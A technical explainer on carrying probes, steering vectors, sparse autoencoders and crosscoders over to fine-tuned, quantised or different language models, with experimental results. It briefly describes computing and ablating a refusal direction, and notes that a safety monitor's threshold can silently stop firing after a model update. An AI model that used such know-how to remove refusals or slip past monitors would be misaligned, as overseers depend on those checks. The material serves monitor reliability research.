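# Porting sparse dictionaries, crosscoders and steering vectors between model versions

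## What is being ported, and why can a new model version break it?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the intermediate numbers it computes. Much of the work on large language models produces tools, such as a detector that picks up a concept inside the model, a vector that pushes the model towards some behaviour, or a dictionary that breaks the model's internal state into parts a person can name. In this report, an *artefact* is any such tool that researchers have fitted to the internals of one particular model.

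But developers fine-tune models, compress them to cut running costs, train them further and eventually replace them. *Porting* an artefact means using it on a different model (the *target*) from the one it was built on (the *source*), either unchanged or after some conversion. The usual practice is instead to build a *native* artefact directly on the target. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* that researchers build each tool for one model and rebuild it from scratch for the next.

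Some artefacts take far more data and computation to rebuild than others. A detector may need only a hundred labelled sentences. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total for *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of dictionaries and related tools for the five sizes of its open Gemma 3 models. Anyone who runs a detector as a safety monitor on a deployed model also needs to know whether the detector still works after the model is updated.

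### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The length of that vector, $d$, is the model's width; it runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result on top, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector for a token is

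$$h_\ell = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell$$

where $e$ is the token's initial vector and $o_k$ is what layer $k$ added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix and writes back by adding the output of another.

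A token's *activation* at layer $\ell$ is the vector $h_\ell$. Some layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. Many artefacts therefore use only the last token's activation.

Most of them also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the $d$-dimensional space. If the direction $w$ stands for positive sentiment, the dot product $w^\top h$ should be large for a glowing review and small for a hostile one. Such a direction usually involves many coordinates. One proposed reason is *superposition*, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as a model representing more concepts than a layer has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Matching each concept to a single direction is an idealisation. Armstrong and colleagues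 note that even refusal, the textbook example of a single direction, can require several in broader contexts.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* detects a concept. The simplest recipe starts with texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and averages the activations of each group to get $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. The probe direction is the difference

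$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

and the score of a new text is the dot product of its activation with $\Delta\mu$. The probe reports the concept when the score passes a threshold, for instance the score of the point halfway between the two means. Armstrong and colleagues make a sentiment probe in this way from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. Other recipes train a classifier, or correct the difference for the spread within each group, but the product is always $d$ numbers and a threshold.

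A *steering vector* changes behaviour, and the commonest way to make one is the same subtraction. To get a refusal direction, for example, Armstrong and colleagues subtract the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They then add the direction to the activations at a chosen layer while the model writes its answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, \hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $m$ is the typical length of an activation in that model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The opposite intervention, $h' = h - (\hat{r}^\top h)\,\hat{r}$, removes the part of the activation along the direction.

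A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) requires no labels and no concept chosen in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper behind the release, define its encoder and decoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

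where $x$ is the activation and $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $d$. Each entry is a *latent*. A row of $W_{enc}$ determines when the latent is active, and a column of $W_{dec}$ is the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. In the JumpReLU version it zeroes every entry below a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent; the TopK version keeps only the $K$ largest entries. Training minimises

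$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the designer will accept in exchange for fewer of them. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' activations (an L1 penalty) instead of the number of active latents. The residual-stream dictionaries in the Gemma release have between about 16,000 and a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. Sparsity makes the result readable, because a person can read the texts on which one latent is active and name it. McDougall and colleagues use *feature* only for a concept the model itself represents. The distinction matters for porting because a latent may capture its feature only partly or not at all.

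### Why an artefact belongs to one model

Each of these artefacts is a list of numbers whose order must match the order of the coordinates in an activation. For example, the seventeenth number in a probe multiplies the seventeenth coordinate. The transformer architecture doesn't determine what that coordinate is used for.

A short calculation makes the point. Take a trained model and a rotation matrix $R$, so that $R^\top R = I$. Multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the other side. All activations turn from $h$ into $Rh$, but a layer that used to compute $Wh$ now computes

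$$(W R^\top)(R h) = W h$$

which is the same as before. The model gives the same output for every input. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, describe the outcome as "an identical function with completely different coordinates". An old artefact does not survive the change. In two dimensions, a probe $w = (1, 0)$ gives the activation $h = (3, 0)$ a score of 3. After a quarter turn the activation is $(0, 3)$ and the old probe gives it 0, although nothing about the model's behaviour has changed. The correct probe is now $Rw = (0, 1)$.

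Real models are slightly less symmetrical than this. A few coordinates in a large transformer often take extreme values, which we wouldn't expect if the axes were wholly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation by showing that the special axes disappear when plain gradient descent replaces Adam. These axes are little help in porting an artefact, because Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so the random initial weights still determine which coordinates become special and what they represent.

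A model trained from a new random start therefore has its own coordinates, even if its architecture and training data match an earlier model's. A new model may also have a different width, in which case the old probe has the wrong number of entries and the software stops with an error. A new model of the same width is more dangerous, because the old probe still returns a score, but a meaningless one.

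Models can differ in the scale of their activations as well as in their axes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure how much activations vary per dimension within a class of texts, and get about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A steering vector of suitable length for the Llama model would have almost no effect in the Gemma model.

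Fine-tuning is different because it starts from the parent's weights. The two models have identical activations before the first update, and each update moves them a little further apart. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect the changes to be limited in scope because fine-tuning typically uses far less compute than the training before it. The old artefact is therefore worth trying, but it may not work. A concept's direction can tilt, or all the scores can shift by a constant, which leaves a threshold in the wrong place. The model can also learn a concept that the old dictionary has no entry for, or keep a concept's direction the same but connect it to different behaviour.

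### From a rounded copy to an unrelated model

How much trouble to expect depends on how far the target lies from the source. The table runs from near to far.

| Target | What it has in common with the source | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | The same weights, rounded to fewer bits | Rounding error; with some methods, the coordinates |
| Light fine-tune | Starting weights, width, layers, tokeniser | Small shifts, mostly around the new task |
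| Chat model made from a base model | Starting weights, width, layers, usually the tokeniser | Larger shifts, and conversations as the typical input |
| Later checkpoint of one training run | Architecture and the earlier weights | Anything the model learned or reorganised in between |
| Another size in the same family | Usually the tokeniser and similar training data | Width, coordinates, often the number of layers |
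| Another family | Perhaps much of the public text in the training data | All of the above |

A *base model* has only been through pre-training, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text. A *chat model* is the same model after further training to follow instructions and converse. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training. Checkpoints fit only roughly into this order, because two copies saved an hour apart late in training may be more alike than a base model and its chat version, while a copy from the first days of training may lack the concept entirely.

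Even quantising a model, which seems the safest change, can break an artefact. This case is common, because researchers compute artefacts on full-precision weights while deployed models usually run on other ones, with 4-bit versions as the standard (Varshney, 2026, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*). *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) raises the worry that rounding may damage some features and spare others, so the features found at full precision may no longer be the ones the deployed model uses. Some quantisation methods also apply the rotation from the calculation above. Rounding works badly when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, so *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) first multiplies the residual stream by a random orthogonal matrix, which spreads the large values over all coordinates, and folds the matrix into the neighbouring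 weights so that the output stays the same. An unconverted SAE would then be useless on the quantised model, even though that model behaves almost exactly like the original. Whoever made the copy knows the matrix and can easily fix this by applying it to the artefact too.

When two models differ in depth, as a model and its fine-tune do not, it is unclear which layer of the target corresponds to a given layer of the source. Armstrong and colleagues compare Llama models with 16 layers in the smallest and 80 in the largest, and match layers by relative depth, so layer 8 of the smallest is paired with layer 40 of the largest. This is a convention, and other pairings might be better. If the models use different tokenisers, one may split a word into three tokens where the other uses one, so their activations no longer pair up token by token. Comparing only the last token of each prompt avoids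 most of this problem.

A new release may be a fine-tune of its predecessor or a model trained from scratch under the same family name, so its version number does not show where it belongs on this scale.

### Ways of carrying an artefact over

Reusing the artefact unchanged takes the least work. It requires access only to the target's activations, with no labels, no training and no source model. It only makes sense when the target has kept the source's coordinates, which in practice means the target is a fine-tune, a nearby checkpoint or a quantised copy without a rotation. A variant trains the old artefact a little further. McDougall and colleagues make their dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 this way, starting from the base versions' dictionaries and training on text generated by the chat models.

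Another route is to train one dictionary on both models together. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *crosscoder*, which gives each latent a single activation for both models and a separate decoder vector in each. It requires no labels or common coordinates, so it can in principle join any two models, although Lindsey and colleagues caution that nobody may know which layers to pair when the models are very different. It also requires a full dictionary training run with access to both models. This produces a new dictionary whose latents somebody has to interpret afresh, and it does not by itself transfer an existing probe or SAE. Crosscoders are therefore better suited to *model diffing*, the comparison of two models' internals to find out what changed, than to preserving existing probes and dictionaries.

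The remaining route is to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's and apply it to the artefact. The map is usually *affine*, meaning a matrix plus an offset, $h_B \approx M h_A + b$. Fitting it requires *paired activations*, which are the activations of both models on the same prompts, so either the source model or its stored activations must be available. The prompts need no labels, and the regression has a closed-form solution that takes far less compute than training a dictionary. However, the regression cannot determine how to translate a direction along which the source activations don't vary across those prompts.

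How much work porting saves depends on the artefact. If the labels describe the text, as with harmful and harmless instructions, anyone who still has the prompts can run them through the new model and subtract the mean activations again. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this for refusal, and value the ported direction mainly as evidence that the two models have a corresponding mechanism. Porting does save work when the labelled data are gone or private, or when the artefact is a large SAE with thousands of latents that people have already examined and named.

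### What counts as success

"The artefact still works" can mean several things. For a dictionary, the first check is usually reconstruction. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces,

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ as the average activation. *Loss recovered* measures how much of the model's skill at predicting the next token survives when $\hat{x}$ takes the place of $x$, on a scale where deleting the activation counts as 0 and leaving it alone counts as 1.

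For a probe, the test is detection. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so that 0.5 is chance. For a steering vector, the test is the change in behaviour, such as the share of requests the model refuses, preferably alongside a measure of how much the intervention disturbs unrelated text. A result of this kind needs the native artefact beside it. Armstrong and colleagues use the ratio

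$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the outcome without any artefact. If the target's own vector raises refusals from 0 to 50 per cent and the ported one raises them to 40, then $R$ is 0.8. The ratio becomes unreliable when the native artefact hardly works either.

Sameness of meaning is harder to define. It could mean that a latent has the same direction in both models, or that it is active on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues draw this distinction for features in different layers of one model. It also applies between models, because rotating the activation space changes every direction without changing which inputs activate each latent. A stricter definition would also require the latent to have the same effect on what the model does next.

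These tests can give different results in ordinary cases. Explained variance is an average dominated by common, high-variance features, so a latent for something rare, such as a request for help with a weapon, could stop working without visibly changing it. A dictionary can also produce the same reconstruction from a different selection of latents, whose names are then wrong.

A monitor can stop working after a model update even if its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, stays perfect. Suppose harmless texts score between 0 and 1, harmful texts score between 2 and 3, and the alarm threshold is 1.5. If an update lowers every score by 2, the ranking is unchanged, but the monitor never raises an alarm. Varshney recommends pairing any ranking measure with one that is sensitive to scale, since moving the threshold fixes a uniform shift but helps much less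 when the signal has weakened relative to the noise.

The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the best direction for producing it. Sadeghi and Becker explain that if activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$, the best linear detector is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ rather than the difference in means, $\Delta\mu$. Suppose the concept shifts activations by $(1, 1)$, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, with variances 1 and 100. The best detector is then proportional to $(1, 0.01)$, which as a steering vector would leave out almost all of the concept's shift along the second coordinate. Detection and steering can differ even more because later layers may not use the information that a probe reads. For example, a probe for harmful requests could stay accurate through a fine-tune that stops the model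 from refusing them.

A steering effect also doesn't show that a vector represents the intended concept. A large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so a ported vector has to outperform random vectors of the same length before its effect is evidence about the concept. A failure to steer doesn't show that the new model lacks the concept, either. A vector with the right direction will do nothing if it is too short and ruin the output if it is too long, even in a model that represents the concept well.

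## Does a sparse autoencoder work unchanged on the next version?

An experiment from July 2024 set the pattern for later tests of unchanged SAEs. Researchers trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They trained each SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer, using text from the Pile, a large public collection of mixed documents. They then used each base SAE to reconstruct the corresponding chat model's activations, and each chat SAE to reconstruct the base model's.

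### Swapping dictionaries between base and chat models

These are the results for Mistral, at layer 16, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents:

| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents per token | Model's loss, without → with SAE | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 → 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 → 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
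| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 → 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 → 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

On the chat model, the base SAE recovers almost as much loss as the native one, 98.85 per cent against 99.01. It explains less of the variance, 60.9 per cent against 69.2, even though it uses 25 more latents per token.

Loss recovered is so high because it is measured against deleting the activation, and by layer 16 the residual stream holds nearly everything the model has worked out about the text. Deleting it raises the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores above 95 per cent. The researchers themselves called this baseline very unrealistic. The shortfalls from full recovery, 1.15 per cent for the base SAE and 0.99 per cent for the native one, are more informative. The base SAE therefore adds about a sixth more loss than the native one, and its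 squared reconstruction error is about a quarter larger.

On Qwen's chat model, the base SAE recovers more of the loss than the native SAE (97.6 per cent against 95.8) but explains much less of the variance (59 per cent against 76). Measuring only loss recovered would therefore make the base SAE look like the better of the two.

### Very long activations, and a model that changed too much

The table leaves out about one token in 500, because the researchers excluded every activation whose length exceeded a cut-off, which for Mistral was roughly three times the average. In the chat model, 53 per cent of these outliers were the token that marks the beginning of a text, and another 46 per cent were newlines. The SAEs could not reconstruct such outliers when they came from the other model. One likely reason is their size, since a shift of a few per cent in a very long vector can be as large as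 a whole ordinary activation.

With the outliers included, the base SAE's explained variance on the Mistral chat model drops from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent. On the Qwen chat model it drops from 59 to minus 160 per cent, so the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation. A few tokens can have this effect because the error is squared. If one token in 500 has a squared error 1,000 times the typical one, it contributes twice as much as the other 499 together. The error also spreads when the reconstruction replaces the real activation inside the model, because later tokens attend to the beginning-of-text token.

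Someone who only wants to read the latents on ordinary words can skip these tokens, but skipping them doesn't help if the SAE's output has to replace the activation while the model runs.

Transfer failed for a third pair of models, the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, even without the outliers. The base SAE recovered 25 per cent of the chat model's loss, compared with 99 per cent for the native SAE, and its explained variance was about minus 1,500 per cent. It also activated 219 latents per token, compared with 60 for the native SAE. The researchers traced the failure to the weights, which differ far more between the two versions of Gemma v1 2B than between other models and their fine-tunes. So knowing that one model is the chat version of another isn't enough to tell whether an SAE will transfer.

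*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* is a student project that extends the test to narrower fine-tunes, one of Mistral-7B on mathematics problems and one of Gemma-2b on Python code. It has no SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models for comparison, so the baseline is the same SAE applied to the base model it was trained on.

| Fine-tune | Similarity of activations to the base model's (cosine) | Loss added by the SAE, base → fine-tune | Explained variance, base → fine-tune | Mean correlation per latent |
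|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.96 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 68% → 58% | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2b, Python | 0.67 | 0.51 → 4.21 | 97% → −1,027% | 0.39 |

The last column is based on the correlation between a latent's activations on the same tokens in the base model and in the fine-tune, which the project team measured for a sample of about 1,000 latents per model. In Mistral, nearly all the latents activated much as before, although explained variance again fell while the added loss hardly changed. In Gemma, about a tenth still had a correlation above 0.8, which the team thought might be noise.

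The Gemma result is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Python model started from the chat version of Gemma-2b and so inherits the failure found in 2024, with a second round of training on top. It does provide a useful warning sign. On the base model, 48 per cent of the SAE's latents never activated, but almost all of those latents did on the fine-tune, if only weakly. If many dead latents start activating, the activations have probably moved somewhere the dictionary was never trained to describe. Checking for this requires no native SAE.

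### Repairing the old dictionary with a little training

The 2024 group also trained the base SAE a little further on the chat model's activations. For Mistral they used 5 million tokens, less than one per cent of the 800 million used to train the native SAE. They kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty and made the batches smaller, without tuning any of these settings. This time they left the outliers in.

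| SAE on the Mistral chat model, all tokens | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 98.38% | 32.2% |
| Base SAE after 5 million more tokens | 86 | 98.75% | 65.4% |
| Native SAE, 800 million tokens | 101 | 99.01% | 69.4% |

The short training run closed most of the gap with the native SAE and produced a sparser dictionary. For Qwen, training on 2.5 million activations raised explained variance from −160% to 74%, two points below the native SAE. Most of the improvement probably comes from learning to handle the outliers, since they account for most of the unchanged SAE's reconstruction error.

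The researchers did not check whether the repaired SAE's latents were as easy to interpret as the native SAE's, or whether they still matched their old descriptions. They also did not try the repair on Gemma v1 2B, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few million tokens are enough to repair a dictionary that has failed outright.

### Newer models and the public suites

SAEs trained on the base model transferred better to the chat model in Gemma 2 than in Gemma v1 2B. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope suite for Gemma 2 consisted mostly of SAEs trained on base models, but included some trained on the 9-billion-parameter chat model. Google DeepMind compared the two kinds on 1,024 answers written by the chat model. Inserting a base SAE into the chat model raised the loss only slightly more than inserting one trained on the chat model. The base SAEs again compared less well on the share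 of variance left unexplained.

The team's tentative explanation was that fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and that it also adds some chat-specific features which have little effect on the next token. If that is right, the loss would barely increase when a base dictionary is reused unchanged, even though the dictionary would miss the new features, which someone studying chat behaviour would want to find.

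Many researchers accept the risk. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) intervenes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a Gemma Scope SAE from the base model, although Google DeepMind had also published SAEs for the chat version. For its other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it uses an SAE made for the instruction-tuned model. Researchers seem to choose SAEs based on availability at least as often as on any test of transfer.

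For Gemma 3, every base dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 has a counterpart for the chat model, so users no longer have to rely on base dictionaries. Google DeepMind made these counterparts by training the base dictionaries further, as described earlier. The prompts came from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two open collections of real conversations. According to the technical paper, this training converges faster than starting from scratch, makes the number of active latents easier to control, and allows direct comparison between each finished dictionary and its base counterpart.

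*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* notes, citing Paulo and Belrose, that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. Dictionaries trained separately on the base and chat models would therefore differ even if the models were identical. Starting the chat dictionary from the base dictionary keeps latent 5,000 close to where it was, so its old description may still be right.

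The pattern also holds for a *diffusion language model*, which starts from masked text and fills in the gaps over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained SAEs at six depths of one such model, Dream-7B, and applied them to its instruction-tuned version. The SAEs did almost equally well on both versions except at the deepest layer, where one would expect trouble first because the changes made by every earlier layer have accumulated. The 2024 swaps used only middle layers, which may have made transfer look easier than it is near the output.

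There is less evidence on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. *Resa* (2025) uses an SAE to transfer reasoning ability from one model to another. Its alternative settings include fine-tuning an existing SAE on the reasoning model's activations and training a new one from scratch. Reasoning training changes both the weights and the model's typical text, so success on ordinary chat models is only a rough guide to how well an old SAE would work on a reasoning model.

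### Pruned and quantised copies

Compression changes a model without teaching it anything, so one might expect an SAE to keep working afterward. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B after *pruning*, which sets weights to zero. They removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers using WANDA, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. They then compared the original Gemma Scope SAE with a new one trained from scratch, both on the pruned model.

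At layer 12 of the residual stream, the old SAE recovered 98.8 per cent of the loss and the new one 98.2. The old SAE explained 86.7 per cent of the variance and the new one 88.3. Gupte and colleagues also pruned a quarter of the old SAE's own weights, and it scored about the same as before. They conclude that training a new SAE for each compressed model may be unnecessary.

This is encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. The new SAE preserved the pruned model's predictions slightly less well than the old one did, even though it was trained on that model, so it may simply not have been a very good SAE. Reconstruction error is also an insensitive measure. In the smaller GPT-2, Gupte and colleagues could delete up to 90 per cent of an SAE's weights with only a slight rise in reconstruction error on the residual stream, so a low error is weak evidence that individual latents still function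 as they did before.

Evan Duan looks at individual latents in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*. He rounds the weights of a model to between 8 and 4 bits, runs the original and the rounded model on identical text, and passes both sets of activations through the same unchanged SAE. Each latent then has two series of values, $x_t$ from the original model and $y_t$ from the rounded one, and its score is the correlation between them. Above 0.9 Duan counts the latent as surviving, between 0.5 and 0.9 as degraded, and below 0.5 as damaged. *Perplexity*, the usual check on a compressed model, is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. The results for Gemma-2-2B, again at layer 12, were:

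| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Surviving | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicts text slightly better, but nearly a fifth of the active latents degrade. At 6 bits, perplexity rises by only 4 per cent, but half the latents fall below the threshold. The much smaller Pythia-70M shows a similar decline, with 62 per cent of its latents remaining above the threshold at 6 bits.

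The latents that suffer most are the weak ones. Suppose rounding adds independent noise $n_t$ to a latent, so that $y_t = x_t + n_t$. The correlation is then

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathrm{Var}(n)/\mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

and it drops below 0.9 once the noise variance exceeds about 23 per cent of the latent's own variance. A latent that sometimes activates very strongly has a large variance and can absorb more noise. Duan's data fit this picture. Among the quarter of Gemma latents with the lowest peak activation, 5 per cent survive rounding to 6 bits, compared with 92 per cent in the highest quarter. A simple classifier that sees only statistics from the original model predicts which latents will survive with an AUROC of 0.97. A team could therefore get a fair idea of which latents are at risk before it compresses anything.

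The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages, which depend on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80 per cent of latents survive with a threshold of 0.8 and 44 per cent with a threshold of 0.95. Duan used plain rounding rather than methods designed to reduce the error, so the 4-bit row probably overstates the damage for many deployed models. The finding that perplexity improves is also shaky. Even in the more careful of two evaluations, the unrounded Gemma model had a perplexity of 46, which is suspiciously high for its size and suggests that something in the set-up was hurting its performance.

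Duan also pruned Gemma-2-2B, removing only 16 per cent of the weights in the affected layers, and found that just 39 per cent of latents survived. Gupte and colleagues removed half and saw hardly any loss. The pruning method may explain part of the difference, since Duan dropped the smallest weights without regard to their inputs. But the two experiments also measure different things. Gupte and colleagues measure whether the old dictionary can describe the pruned model's activations, which it can do with a different selection of latents. Duan measures whether each latent still activates on the same tokens to the same degree. A low correlation doesn't prove that the SAE has broken, because the compressed model may represent the text differently, in which case the SAE's latents correctly reflect the change. Telling the two explanations apart would require a native SAE or a test of how the latents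 affect the output, and Duan leaves such causal tests to later work.

### What predicts success

The quickest check is to compare the weights of the two models. An unusually large difference explained the failure on Gemma v1 2B, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder will still work. When Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B's weights to 6 bits, they kept an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals, yet half the latents degraded.

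Comparing activations is more direct and only requires running both models on the same text. If two activations have the same length and cosine similarity $\cos\theta$, the squared length of their difference is $2(1-\cos\theta)$ times the squared length of either one. For the mathematics version of Mistral, the cosine similarity is 0.965, which gives about 7 per cent. For the Python version of Gemma, it is 0.669, which gives 66 per cent, so the difference is almost as large as the activation itself. These are only two cases, and the student project that measured them describes the method as an unproven heuristic.

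The direction of the difference matters as well as its size. While the set $S$ of active latents stays the same, an SAE is an affine function. If an update moves an activation from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the reconstruction error changes from $\varepsilon$ to

$$\varepsilon + (I - W_{dec}^{S} W_{enc}^{S})\,\delta$$

where $W_{enc}^{S}$ and $W_{dec}^{S}$ keep only the rows and columns of the active latents. If $\delta$ merely strengthens or weakens features that these latents already describe, the product $W_{dec}^{S} W_{enc}^{S}\,\delta$ is close to $\delta$ and the error hardly changes. If $\delta$ points somewhere new, nearly all of it ends up in the error. This is why an old SAE can cope with a fine-tune that reweights existing features and still miss whatever the fine-tune added.

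Activation norms need a separate check because an average over all tokens can hide a few very large activations, while an average of squared errors can come almost entirely from them. Listing the activations with the largest norms in both models and scoring them separately from the rest avoids both problems.

The text an SAE was trained on can matter more than the model. The Mistral chat SAE explained 69.2 per cent of the variance in its own model's activations on the Pile, but only 54.4 per cent on answers the model wrote to about 50 instructions. The base SAE explained 60.9 per cent on the Pile and 49.7 per cent on the answers. Changing the text lowered the chat SAE's figure by 15 points, while replacing it with the base SAE lowered the figure by 8 points on the Pile and 5 on the answers. A native SAE trained on web text can therefore be a poor choice for monitoring conversations, and an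 old SAE with some further training on the chat model's own answers may well do better.

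## How does a crosscoder build one dictionary for two models?

A crosscoder avoids the limits of an unchanged SAE by using a new dictionary that covers both models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described their October 2024 note on the method as preliminary. Much of the practical detail comes from researchers who reproduced the results on open models and from Anthropic's February 2025 follow-up.

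### One set of latents, two sets of decoder vectors

Training a crosscoder begins with running both models on the same text. For each token, model A gives an activation $x^A$ at the chosen layer and model B gives $x^B$. The encoder turns the pair into a single list of latent activations,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^A\,x^A + W_{enc}^B\,x^B + b_{enc}\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent therefore adds up evidence from both models before it becomes active. Each model has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation from the common list:

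$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^B + b^B$$

Latent $i$ adds the vector $d_i^A$ to model A's reconstruction and $d_i^B$ to model B's, both scaled by the same activation $f_i(x)$ on any given token. The two vectors can differ in direction and length. The crosscoder amounts to an SAE trained on $x^A$ and $x^B$ concatenated into one vector.

Training minimises the average over all tokens of

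$$L = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors of the two models. The third is an L1 penalty that multiplies each latent's activation by the combined length of its decoder vectors. Without the lengths, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstructions.

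A crosscoder doesn't need the two models to share coordinates. If model B's activations are rotated by a matrix $R$, replacing $W_{enc}^B$ with $W_{enc}^B R^\top$ and each $d_i^B$ with $R\,d_i^B$ gives the same latent activations, errors and decoder lengths. The loss is therefore the same, so training can find an equally good dictionary in either set of coordinates. The two models can also have different widths.

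### What the penalty favours

Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1. The dictionary can cover it with one shared latent, at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per unit of activation, or with two exclusive latents, one per model, whose penalties also add up to 2. So the penalty doesn't favour sharing. The shared latent is still preferable because it takes up one place in the dictionary instead of two, as *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* mentions.

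The summed penalty produces latents that belong to only one model because a decoder vector shrinks to zero unless it improves its own model's reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty. Treating the two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalising its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^A \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^B \rVert^2}$, would give a penalty of 1.41 for the shared latent and still 2 for the exclusive pair. It would not produce latents that belong to only one model, because it barely penalises a short second vector. If a latent has a vector of length 1 in model A, adding one of length 0.1 in model B raises the square root from 1 to only 1.005, but raises the sum from 1 to 1.1.

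Lindsey and colleagues used the sum throughout. They note that the square root gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and may be preferable when nobody needs to find model-specific features. Someone who only wants to carry labels from one model to another doesn't need to find them, but nearly all later work has aimed at model diffing and so has kept the sum. Even for diffing, the sum can make a concept look exclusive to one model when both represent it. Minder and colleagues reduce this error with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK.

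### How labels and steering vectors carry over

Suppose someone reads the texts on which a latent is most active and labels it "requests for medical advice". The label applies to both models because the latent has only one activation. Its two decoder vectors are candidate steering vectors for the same concept. If adding $d_i^A$ makes model A treat a question as medical, then $d_i^B$ is the vector to try in model B.

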